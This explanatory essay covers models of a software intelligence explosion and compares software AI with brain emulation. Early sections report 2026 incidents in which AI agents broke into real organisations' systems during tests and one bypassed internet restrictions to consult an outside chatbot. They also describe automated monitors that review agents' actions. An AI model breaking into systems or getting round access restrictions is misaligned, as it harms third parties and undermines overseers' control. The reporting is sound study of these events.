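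The Indian Express lists three unreleased models whose training runs ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. These dates don't show whether each model helped to design the next, since work on one model may start long before its predecessor is finished. If each did help, the generation time would be only one or two months. A self-sustaining loop would also need each new model to speed up research by more than the last did, and a single doubling of the pace is too little evidence to show whether this is happening.

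### The pauses of 2026

Chalmers thought that if an intelligence explosion didn't happen, the most likely reason would be that someone decided against it. In 2026 both companies interrupted part of their own AI research loop. In July, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after it discovered the break-in. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

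Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs bypassed a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Agents need tools to write and run code, so besides delaying its next model, OpenAI could not use its best automated researchers during the pause.

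These pauses are evidence against any account in which the loop runs unchecked once it starts. Training requires chips that a company controls, and both companies were willing to stop using some of them. But the pauses were limited, and they came after agents had broken through restrictions. Anthropic finished training two new models between August and October, and METR still found that Anthropic's progress over the year had roughly doubled. Each company also acted alone. Anthropic writes that a pause by one company would mainly change who is ahead, and that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

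Other programs do most of the day-to-day checking. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor examined their actions before they took effect. It blocked more than 21,000 of the roughly one billion decisions Anthropic analysed that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks. About 50 of these reach a person.

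## Models of an intelligence explosion driven by software alone

METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The next gain could be larger or smaller, depending on whether AI speeds up research more than research gets harder. Several economists and AI researchers have tried to work out which will happen using equations. Many of their models hold the number of chips fixed, because chip factories take years to build, while better software can run on existing machines as soon as it is written.

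In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used "return on cognitive reinvestment" to mean how much extra thinking a mind gains by spending thought on improving itself. This return is unknown and could be very poor. If 1,000 units of work bring a gain equal to their base-10 logarithm, which is 3, reinvesting those 3 units raises the gain only to 3.0013, and later rounds add even less. A middling return would resemble that of the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, and AI would gradually raise the growth rate.

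Yudkowsky himself argued for a much higher return, because an AI could use its gains to expand and speed up its own mind. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computing, but have never been able to use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. He proposed that each side write down its return curve so that the curves could be tested against historical evidence.

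### Returns to research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, wrote down such a curve. They assume that AI does all the research that improves AI software and that the stock of chips stays the same. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including network designs, training methods and data.

Their simplest version measures progress in papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and an unlimited number of them fit into eight months. Discoveries get harder in both cases, but progress speeds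 up only if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the number of researchers.

The full model replaces papers with cumulative research, R, which is all the work ever done in the field. The returns to research, r, are the number of times software doubles when R doubles once. If software and R both start at 1, the software level is Rʳ. Software can also improve by gaining new abilities, and Eth and Davidson count a new ability as a doubling if it adds as much to research as running twice as many copies would.

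Since AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the speed of research is proportional to the software level:

dR/dt = cRʳ

The constant c sets the starting speed. After R has doubled, the next doubling requires twice as much work, but the chips can now do 2ʳ times as much work per month. The next doubling therefore takes 2 ÷ 2ʳ, or 2¹⁻ʳ, times as long as the last. This factor is less than one only if r is above 1, so progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below.

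Suppose that the first doubling of R takes 12 months. If r is 1.2, each later doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so they last 12, 10.4, 9.1 and 7.9 months, and the whole infinite series adds up to about 93 months. If r is 0.7, each takes 1.23 times as long, so they last 12, 14.8, 18.2 and 22.4 months, and the total has no limit. Small differences in r have large effects:

| r | Length of each doubling of R, relative to the last | Time until software is 1,000 times better | Time until the equation reaches infinity |
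|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2,400 years | Never |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 79 years | Never |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.3 years | 7.7 years |
| 1.4 | 0.76 | 3.6 years | 4.1 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.9 years | 2 years |

Eth and Davidson time doublings of software rather than doublings of research, so their ratios differ slightly. With r at 0.7, each doubling of software takes 1.35 times as long as the last. The dividing line is r = 1 in both methods.

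Eth and Davidson also start from a much faster pace than the one in the table. The chips that train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expect that number to reach many millions within a few years. They guess that using this many copies as researchers might shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from six months to one or two. If the doubling time started at one month, even an r of 0.7, which leads to a fizzle, would make software about 30 times better in the first year, before progress slowed.

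The jump may be smaller than the number of copies suggests. The first AI able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts.

### Why the equation reaches infinity

If r is 1.2, the fifty-first doubling of R would take about eight and a half hours, and software would by then be a billion billion times better than at the start. The equation allows this because it keeps r constant and puts no limit on how good software can get. A fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of programs, so there must be a best one. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches that limit and to reach zero there.

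The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) adds that growth of this kind in finite natural systems typically slows long before it would become infinite, and follows an S-shaped curve. It also says nobody knows where AI research would begin to slow. The 93 months in the example therefore mark the point beyond which the equation has no meaning, and are not a forecast of when anything will happen. The equation is informative only about the period before that point, while r stays above 1.

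The equation also assumes that every discovery improves the researchers at once, but many discoveries don't help them until a company trains a new model, which can take months. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. But shorter runs use up part of the efficiency gain. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company that trained in a third of the time would have only a tenfold gain left for improving the model. An explosion would require r to stay above 1 even after accounting for this loss. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the period between full automation and strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long.

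The nuclear pile that Yudkowsky compares to self-improving AI shows how much such delays matter. Its neutrons doubled only every two minutes because the reaction depended on the 0.6 per cent of them that were released late, by the decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately had multiplied by the same factor on their own, they would have doubled every tenth of a second.

### Estimating r

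Nobody can measure r for AI researchers until AI does all the research, so Eth and Davidson estimate it from years when people did the work. They compare how often software doubled with how often total research doubled. The most relevant data come from image recognition, where the computing power needed to train a program to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured research effort by counting people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4.

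Epoch's central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for programs that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson made a rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general by dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

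Most of these figures measure training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs trained models. Eth and Davidson think the two improve at similar rates. They then adjust r upwards, perhaps by a factor of two for improvements that developers make after the main training and by another two for new abilities. This gives a range of about 1 to 4, which they reduce to between 0.5 and 2 because the stock of chips would be fixed.

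The historical data are thus only a starting point, and the adjustments to them are guesses about as large as the difference they are meant to settle. In the table above, the range from 0.5 to 2 includes both a thousandfold improvement in two years and one that takes more than 2,000 years. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software explosion at 30 to 60 per cent, provided that AI has taken over the research, the stock of chips is fixed and people do not intervene.

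### How large an explosion could be

If r is above 1, the size of an explosion depends mainly on how much better software can become before r falls. Eth and Davidson use the human brain as a reference point. A brain that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 10²⁴ over thirty years of growing up and learning. In early 2025, training the largest AI systems took close to 10²⁶ operations, so learning as efficiently as a brain would be a hundredfold improvement.

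Suppose that r stays at 1.2 until software reaches its limit and then falls to zero. If the limit is a hundredfold improvement, the doubling time of research falls from 12 months to 5.6 before progress stops. If the limit is a millionfold improvement, it falls to 1.2 months. The same r could therefore make progress about twice as fast or ten times as fast, depending on how far software can improve.

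In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to estimate the speed and size together. They ran simulations with many values for the uncertain quantities, including the limit. To set the range for the limit, they asked people how software might become more efficient than the brain and how large the gains would be. In the discussion of the paper, one of them accepted that the true uncertainty about the limit is much wider than their range, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Extending the range downward as well would make small explosions more likely too.

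An explosion driven only by software would also have to make up for the missing growth in chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on chips 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold, for combined growth of about 11-fold a year. With a fixed stock of chips, only the threefold growth from algorithms remains, so software would have to improve 2.2 times as fast as it does now to keep AI progress at its current rate.

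### Experiments need chips

AI researchers need computing power to run experiments, so a company with millions of automated researchers but no new chips might not be able to test most of their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined how far thinking can replace experiments, using the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for missing computing power; if it is below 1, each is of limited use without the other.

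Suppose that thinking and computing power count equally at the start, and that the amount of thinking then grows a hundredfold while the chips stay the same. Research proceeds about 30 times as fast if σ is 2, and 10 times as fast if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, the speed of research never doubles, however many researchers the company adds.

With σ below 1, an explosion is possible only if proportional improvements in software get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without help from AI.

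They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 yearly observations. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee, as expected if computing and labour are good substitutes. The estimate for σ was 2.58, which means that halving the price of computing relative to wages makes companies use six times as much of it per employee.

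But leading models also became much larger, and an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted a second version, in which research depends on the number of experiments on models near the size of the leading ones. The cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

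So the same data suggest that an explosion is possible or nearly impossible, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as for training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. As they point out, this amounts to assuming in the second version that the number of large experiments never changed, so that estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

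The experiments also affect how to read the historical estimates of r. Eth and Davidson roughly halve r to allow for fixed chips. If chips and researchers contributed equally to past progress, halving is right only if both grew at the same rate. According to Eth and Davidson, the computing power used to train notable models doubled about every six months. If computing power for experiments grew as fast, while the number of researchers doubled once a year, the combined input doubled 1.5 times a year. If software doubled 1.4 times a year, it doubled 0.93 times for each doubling of the combined input. With fixed chips, doubling the number of researchers raises the combined input by only half a doubling, so r would fall from 1.4 to about 0.47.

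Eth and Davidson's main reply is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If an improved algorithm can train a model of a given quality with a tenth of the computing power, the same chips can run ten times as many experiments of that kind. That would offset some or all of the reduction in r. But the improvement also makes the leading models better, and if the models used in experiments have to improve at the same rate for the results to be useful, the number of useful experiments a company can run stays the same. Whitfill and Wu make this point about their second version, where efficiency gains cancel out.

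Companies could also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. A fixed advantage of this kind gives a large one-time gain but leaves Whitfill and Wu's conditions unchanged. The method can sustain an explosion only if researchers keep improving it, for example until they can predict from models trained with a millionth of the computing power.

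Some research needs few chips. Developers can improve a finished model with better instructions, tools and short additional training, and a single improvement of this kind has often helped as much in a particular field as increasing training compute more than fivefold. AI researchers might also design better experiments, find mistakes before running them and stop them once the result is clear. Yudkowsky argues more generally that such workarounds should be expected because an intelligent agent looks for ways around obstacles, unlike a uranium pile, which does not try to push out the rods that slow its reaction. These are reasons to doubt that σ is zero, but they do not show that it stays above 1 when the amount of thinking has grown a thousandfold and the number of chips has stayed the same.

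### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Eth and Davidson's equation describes the period after AI has taken over all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents models that also cover the present, when people and AI work together. Cunningham works at METR, and his co-authors include Whitfill and Wu.

They separate two kinds of feedback. Past discoveries affect how hard it is to make new ones, with or without AI. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which then helps to find the next improvements. Each effect has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates without extra people or chips if

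(effect of past discoveries) + (effect of algorithms on AI's abilities × effect of AI's abilities on research) > 1

Eth and Davidson's condition is a special case of this. When AI does all the research, a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up research by 1 per cent, so the product in the second bracket is 1. The first term is 1 − 1/r. If r is 1.2, the first term is about 0.17 and the total is about 1.17, which is above 1. If r is 0.7, the first term is about −0.43 and the total is about 0.57, which is below 1.

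This also gives a target for the period before full automation. If r is 1.2, the second bracket has to exceed 0.83, so most of each improvement in AI must already carry over to the next round of research. An AI that writes code faster but leaves people waiting for experiments would not meet this target. AI has already improved AI, but far too weakly for the process to sustain itself. Whitfill and Wu report that in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent.

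Cunningham and colleagues tested the condition with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that METR used at Anthropic. They calculate that each additional point on the index must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. From engineers' reported gains since coding agents appeared, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point. Over ten points, that amounts to a 2.4-fold rise, short of the fourfold rise required. They conclude that the feedback is not currently strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

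Cunningham and colleagues describe their 9 per cent estimate as rough, and the true figure is lower if the engineers overstated their gains. But the researchers also find ample evidence that the figure has been rising, so they do not rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

Their result is compatible with the doubling that METR measured at Anthropic. AI companies keep adding chips and staff, and AI can speed up progress considerably on top of that. The 15 per cent threshold applies to a harder case, in which progress keeps accelerating after the companies stop adding chips and staff.

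AI's contribution could also stop growing if some research tasks remain beyond it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes software improvements that let the same chips do more research from improvements that let AI take over tasks only people could do before. The tasks in the model depend on one another, so the ones left to people limit how much adding AI labour alone can speed up research. If the share of tasks only people can do falls by 0.5 per cent for every 1 per cent improvement in software, software must become four times better to halve that share and a hundred times better to cut it to a tenth. The model leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and training, so it describes only when AI can replace human thinking.

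Eth and Davidson point out that people would move to the tasks that AI could not do. If AI did 95 per cent of the work, people could give the other 5 per cent 20 times as much attention as before. This would give research a large one-time speed-up before full automation.

Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might become very good at improving AI without becoming equally good at other work. The condition could then hold for "narrow" abilities, such as optimising training code, while the "broad" abilities that matter to the rest of the economy improved much more slowly. They also note that extra output could pay for more chips and data, which would ease some of the bottlenecks. This feedback loop depends on factories and power stations, so it would be slower than one in software.

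### The same equation with emulated researchers

In the software model, research produces better researchers. Suppose that emulated people do the research instead, also on a fixed stock of chips, and that nobody improves the emulations. Their number, speed and ability then stay the same, and the equation becomes

dR/dt = c

If the first doubling of cumulative research, R, takes 12 months, the emulations need 24 months for the second and 48 for the third. After 93 months, when the software equation with r at 1.2 reaches infinity, the emulations have increased R less than ninefold. If they have been working on AI software with the same r, that software is about 13 times better, but they work no faster than before. Their equation lacks the term Rʳ, which represents past research producing more or better researchers.

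Making emulations more efficient would restore part of it. Shulman's model of an emulation project has the same form as the software equation. When efficiency rises with the square root of knowledge, the exponent is 0.5, as in the first row of the table. Once engineers have removed all the biological detail a mind doesn't need, the exponent falls towards zero.

In Hanson's economy, emulations build hardware that runs more emulations, so growth is proportional to the size of the economy. This is an exponent of 1, which gives steady exponential growth, however short the doubling time. Yudkowsky observes that Hanson's equations include no mind smarter than any existing human, so they do not address whether such a mind could invent an even smarter one.

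The emulated researchers could supply the missing term by building a software mind that can do their job. After ten further doublings of software efficiency, the chips that first ran one such mind could run 1,024 of them. The chips that ran one emulation would still run only one, so their owner would have little reason to keep using them for emulation.

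## Why software minds are usually expected first

Anyone with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to prefer software minds to emulations once both existed. Researchers also tend to expect software minds to exist first, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, a short AI safety explainer. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people.) Some of the reasons concern which kind of mind someone will build first. Others concern later improvement, and would still apply if emulation arrived first.

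The cases so far differ in what improves, who improves it and how far anyone has got:

| Case | What improves in each round | Who improves it | How long a round takes | What limits it | What people have demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers's argument | The intelligence of the next machine | The machine before it | Unspecified, but decades at most from human-level AI to the next stage | Methods that cannot be extended; gains that shrink | Nothing, since it is an argument |
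| The 2008 roadmap | How closely the model matches the brain | Human engineers | About four years to scan one brain | A perfect copy is no more intelligent than the original | Parts of the scanning and modelling |
| The fruit fly | The accuracy of the model | Human researchers | Years for each map | Missing chemistry, learning and internal states | 91 per cent of 164 predictions agreed with experiments |
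| The mouse | The cost and speed of mapping and recording | Human researchers with AI tracing software | Years for each map | Proofreading; recording a living brain | A map of one cubic millimetre; a cortex simulated from general data |
| Hanson's economy | The number, speed and cost of emulations | Emulated workers | A month for the economy to double | Factories and power; minds that are hard to redesign | Nothing yet |
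| AI research in 2025 and 2026 | AI models and training methods | People and AI agents together | Perhaps one or two months between models | Human review, choice of problems, chips for experiments | Progress at Anthropic about twice as fast as before, by METR's estimate |
| Models of a software explosion | AI software on a fixed stock of chips | AI alone | Shorter each time if r is above 1, longer if it is below | Harder discoveries, experiments, retraining | Estimates of r from research done by people |

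In the work on flies and mice, people make every improvement, with some help from tracing software. A better simulated fly does not speed up the next brain map. Emulations contribute to the research only in Hanson's scenario, which begins after someone has emulated a human. AI systems already help develop their successors, although nobody knows whether this feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

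### Aircraft and birds

Aeroplanes fly with jet engines and metal frames instead of a bird's muscles and feathers, and developers may likewise be able to build minds without copying brains. Schons applies this comparison to language models, which can finish a sentence as a person would but process information with a different architecture from the brain's.

Software minds are usually expected first because a software developer can stop at the first design that works, whereas an emulation has to reproduce one particular design, including all the biological detail that turns out to matter. But having more designs to choose from does not make any of them easy to find. The brain was the only design that people knew in advance would work, so someone who doubted that anyone would find another had a reasonable case for copying it.

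Experts disagreed about this before today's language models existed. Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and let them choose more than one. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reports that none of the respondents from the hundred most-cited AI authors chose whole brain emulation, while 46 per cent of respondents who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence did. The conference-goers may have thought more about emulation, or may have found it more appealing.

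The success of language models, which developers built without copying a brain, is better evidence than either group's opinion. But the two kinds of mind might differ as aircraft and birds do. Aircraft soon flew faster than any bird and carried heavier loads, yet no airliner can land on a branch or find its own fuel. Software minds may likewise surpass humans at some tasks and fall short at others for years, so which kind of mind arrives first depends partly on which abilities count.

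### Partial knowledge of the brain

Another argument for expecting software minds first applies even if developers may have to study the brain to create intelligence. Bostrom describes a range of designs, from emulations, which copy the brain very closely, to AIs that borrow only a few key ideas from it and might think quite unlike humans. Researchers will understand some of the brain before they understand all of it, so a brain-inspired AI could arrive while emulation is still incomplete.

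How much time this saves depends on which discoveries the AI needs. Suppose that emulating a brain takes twenty separate discoveries, each equally likely to come at any moment in the next 60 years. On average, the last of the twenty comes after about 57 years. If any five of them are enough to build an AI, it can be built after about 14 years on average. If the AI needs five particular discoveries, the average wait is about 50 years, and the advantage over emulation falls to about seven years.

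Emulation researchers may also make discoveries that don't help anyone build a software mind. The 2008 roadmap deliberately does without a theory of thought, so following it might not produce one. For example, knowing exactly how a synapse recycles its neurotransmitter is much more useful for emulating the synapse than for designing a better learning algorithm.

AI has so far borrowed only a little from neuroscience. Artificial neural networks consist of simple units joined by connections that strengthen or weaken during learning, an idea familiar decades before anyone mapped a fly's brain. Most of the recent progress has come from more chips, more data and better training methods. Software has moved ahead of emulation, as the argument predicted, but mostly for other reasons.

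### Money and people

Sales of unfinished AI software can fund its further development. A program that does a tenth of an accountant's work is worth buying, and the revenue can fund a program that does two-tenths. Half a map of an accountant's brain can't do any of that work. Companies can also use unfinished AI in their own research, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

The early stages of emulation have some value of their own. Schons thinks that good brain models could let scientists run some experiments on a computer first, such as in mental health research, and could reveal methods of computation that engineers might borrow. But most people who want a simulated fly or mouse are scientists, who pay for it with grants. A simulated mouse can't do a person's job, so emulations would start to do paid work only near the end of the project.

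Far more effort goes into building AI than into emulating brains. Zanichelli and colleagues write that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so few that one person's arrival or departure can affect the field's direction. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest $725 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres for AI. At that rate, the four companies would take about an hour and a quarter to spend the price of Schons's $100 million mouse map, and about seven weeks to spend the $100 billion he expects a first human map to cost.

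In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count capital investment as evidence about when human-level AI will arrive, because investors are risking their own money. This evidence is limited because investors can profit from AI that never reaches human level, so they can invest without believing that it will.

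The forecast that software minds will come first also affects the spending cited as evidence for it. If funders expect software minds first, they have less reason to pay for emulation, and the lack of money delays emulation further. The comparison is therefore a good guide to which will arrive first if current spending continues, but a much weaker guide to which would be harder if both had the same budget.

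More money would also help the software route sooner than brain emulation. An AI company can rent extra chips within days, but a brain-emulation laboratory has to build microscopes, train technicians and wait for tissue to set, swell and absorb stain.

### Changing and testing a mind

The argument that code is easier to change than a scanned brain is mainly about improving a mind once it exists. Salamon said in her talk that a brain "looks a whole lot like spaghetti code" (a badly tangled program), which engineers would have to improve largely by trial and error.

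The contrast between emulated brains and today's AI is weaker than it sounds. Engineers can read the code that trains a language model, but the billions of weights it produces are about as hard to interpret as a mass of synapses, and nobody can rewrite the model's knowledge of geometry line by line.

Developers of software minds also control the process that produces the weights. They can alter the network's design or its training data, train a small version in hours, compare it with the original, and apply the change to a large model if it works. The corresponding process for an emulation is several hundred million years of evolution followed by a human childhood. Engineers would also have no small version of a human brain to experiment on. They could only change the adult they had scanned, or raise an emulated infant in a simulated world, which would take years of subjective time.

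Ease of testing also has some effect on when each kind of mind arrives. An AI developer who makes a mistake can run the training program again. A team that scans a brain destructively and then discovers that it should have stained for another protein needs another brain, and if it was trying to preserve a particular person, it can't try again.

### The case for emulation

Emulation has the advantage of copying something that already works. A sufficiently faithful copy of a human brain can do everything the original can, which was a large part of Hanson's reason for expecting emulation first. Like emulation, training a neural network requires no theory of intelligence, but it isn't guaranteed to produce every human ability.

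One reader commenting on the reading guide compared emulation to stealing a technology instead of designing it. If an advanced civilisation had locked up its nanotechnology nearby, people could spend years improving their lock-picking without producing any nanotechnology, and then get all of it at once. Slow progress towards emulation is therefore weak evidence that its results will arrive gradually. The comparison assumes that emulation will eventually succeed, which critics such as Bray doubt.

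Emulation also has clearer milestones than AI. Researchers can count the neurons they have mapped and progress from worm to fly to mouse to human. Schons expects the first emulations of simple animals, such as flies or fish larvae, within years. AI has no comparable sequence. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading AI tests often stop being useful within two years, because models score almost perfectly or were trained on the questions.

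These milestones are clearest for mapping the brain's wiring, but a wiring map alone is not enough for an emulation. A neuroscientist quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. Researchers have not agreed on how closely such a model must match the animal to count as an emulation.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists and found disagreement about what an emulation would have to copy. Seventy per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strengths, not of molecular details. Yet when asked what someone would have to measure to read a memory from a preserved brain, a majority thought the types and locations of individual biomolecules would matter in at least some cases.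 The two answers are compatible, because the strength of a synapse depends on the molecules in it. But if those molecules have to be measured, a map showing only which neurons connect would be a smaller step towards emulation than it seems.

### Forecasts for AI

Forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner than they did a few years ago. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, down from 2060 in the same survey a year earlier. The researchers put the full automation of labour, which requires companies to use the machines as well as build them, at 2116. Changing the wording of a single survey question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

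Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events, give earlier dates. In July 2026, the site listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters on each question. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on such questions have fallen from about fifty years away to about five, even when the criteria include tasks for a robot.

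*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives later dates. The institute asked when most of its expert panel would agree that AGI existed, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, said 2047. In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

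### Forecasts for emulation

An often-quoted figure for emulation is a 50 per cent chance by 2064. Sandberg (2014) calculated it with his own statistical model in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, and it does not come from the 2008 roadmap. The figure applies only if emulation arrives at all. Earlier versions of the paper gave 2059.

Sandberg's model chooses the unknown quantities at random, works out when emulation would arrive, and repeats this 100,000 times. Each run has these steps:

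1. Choose how much detail an emulation needs, centred on electrophysiology, which is level 5 of the roadmap.
2. Choose a budget for the computer, between $1 million and $1 billion.
3. Choose a future for the price of computing, fitted to past data and levelling off eventually, and find the year when the budget buys enough.
4. Choose a year within the next thirty when serious work on scanning begins, then add about a decade for scanning and a much more uncertain time for learning to interpret the scans.
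5. Take the latest of the three dates, because emulation needs the computer, the scan and the neuroscience.

A quarter of the successful runs end by 2053 and three-quarters by 2080. Only 2.4 per cent end before 2040. In a fifth of all runs, computers never become good enough. That share was 51 per cent when Sandberg used older data on computer prices, although the median date for the successful runs moved by only five years. He warns readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", because the model largely combines his own guesses.

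One of those guesses already looks doubtful. Computing power was the last obstacle in 56 per cent of the runs and neuroscience in 35 per cent, but according to the 2025 survey of the field, the shortage of data is a more fundamental limit than hardware. If so, the date depends mostly on the part of the model that Sandberg found hardest to estimate.

*The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) examined whether emulation was plausible by 2063 and also found the neuroscience hard to predict. It listed the development of tiny probes that could gather data from neurons as one of the two most uncertain factors.

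The neuroscientists whom Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed in 2024 expect a longer wait, with median dates of 2045 for an emulated worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. They also gave a median probability of about 40 per cent that an emulation could, even in theory, be created from the structure of a preserved brain. Only 7 to 12 per cent of the people invited took part, so the profession as a whole may hold different views.

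| Forecast | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The "first general AI system" | 2032 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI better than leading professionals at mainly non-physical work, if before 2100 | 2050 |
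| Sandberg, 2014 | A human emulation running in real time, if ever | 2064 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Neuroscientists, 2024 | A human emulation | 2125 |

The gap between the routes ranges from nine years to almost a century, depending on which rows are compared. The smallest gap is between full automation of labour and the neuroscientists' date for a human emulation. Full automation is a demanding standard, though, because it covers every job and requires employers to adopt the machines. An emulation would meet the neuroscientists' standard even if nobody employed it.

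The AI forecasts also do not strictly exclude emulation. A human emulation that ran fast enough might meet some definitions of human-level machine intelligence, so someone who expected emulation in 2045 could consistently give an early date for AI. Probably few respondents had this in mind, but the possibility means that these surveys measure when people expect machines to match humans more directly than how they expect it to happen.

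Comparing medians can hide how likely emulation is to come first. If Sandberg's distribution is right and someone builds human-level software in 2050, the probability that emulation came first is just under 20 per cent. Slightly less than a quarter of his successful runs produce an emulation before then, and a fifth of all runs never succeed. If the software arrives in 2032 instead, the probability is below 2 per cent, so emulation's chance of arriving first depends heavily on AI being slow.

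### Proposals to hurry emulation

Some people concerned about the dangers of AI have wanted emulation to come first, because software minds might have goals that conflict with ours, whereas an emulated person would begin with human ones. Schons first became interested in emulation partly for this reason. In 2023 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on ambitious technologies, brought researchers together in Oxford to discuss whether emulation could arrive soon enough to help make AI safe.

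Salamon gives several arguments for developing emulation first. Because emulations would resemble people, governments could prepare rules for them in advance. Suppose one country led its rivals by four years, as she says the United States did with the atomic bomb. If it could run emulated researchers a thousand times faster than people, they would have 4,000 subjective years to make AI safe. Emulated researchers would also speed up whenever computers did, so an experimental AI would not seem to them to get faster with each new generation of chips, and this would make it easier to supervise.

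But she was not sure that emulations would be safe. She told her audience that emulations have our values and that this has its downsides, and her slide showed soldiers marching. One example of a downside is Shulman's scenario, in which a government copies people chosen for their loyalty.

Bostrom also argues in *Superintelligence* that emulations could go on to build AI, so a world that developed emulation first would face a second transition later, and both transitions would carry risks. Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI has a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and that the arrival of emulations has an 8 per cent chance. If emulated researchers reduced the later risk from AI to 14 per cent, the total risk would be 1 − 0.92 × 0.86, or about 21 per cent. They would have to reduce it to about 13 per cent for the two routes to be equally risky.

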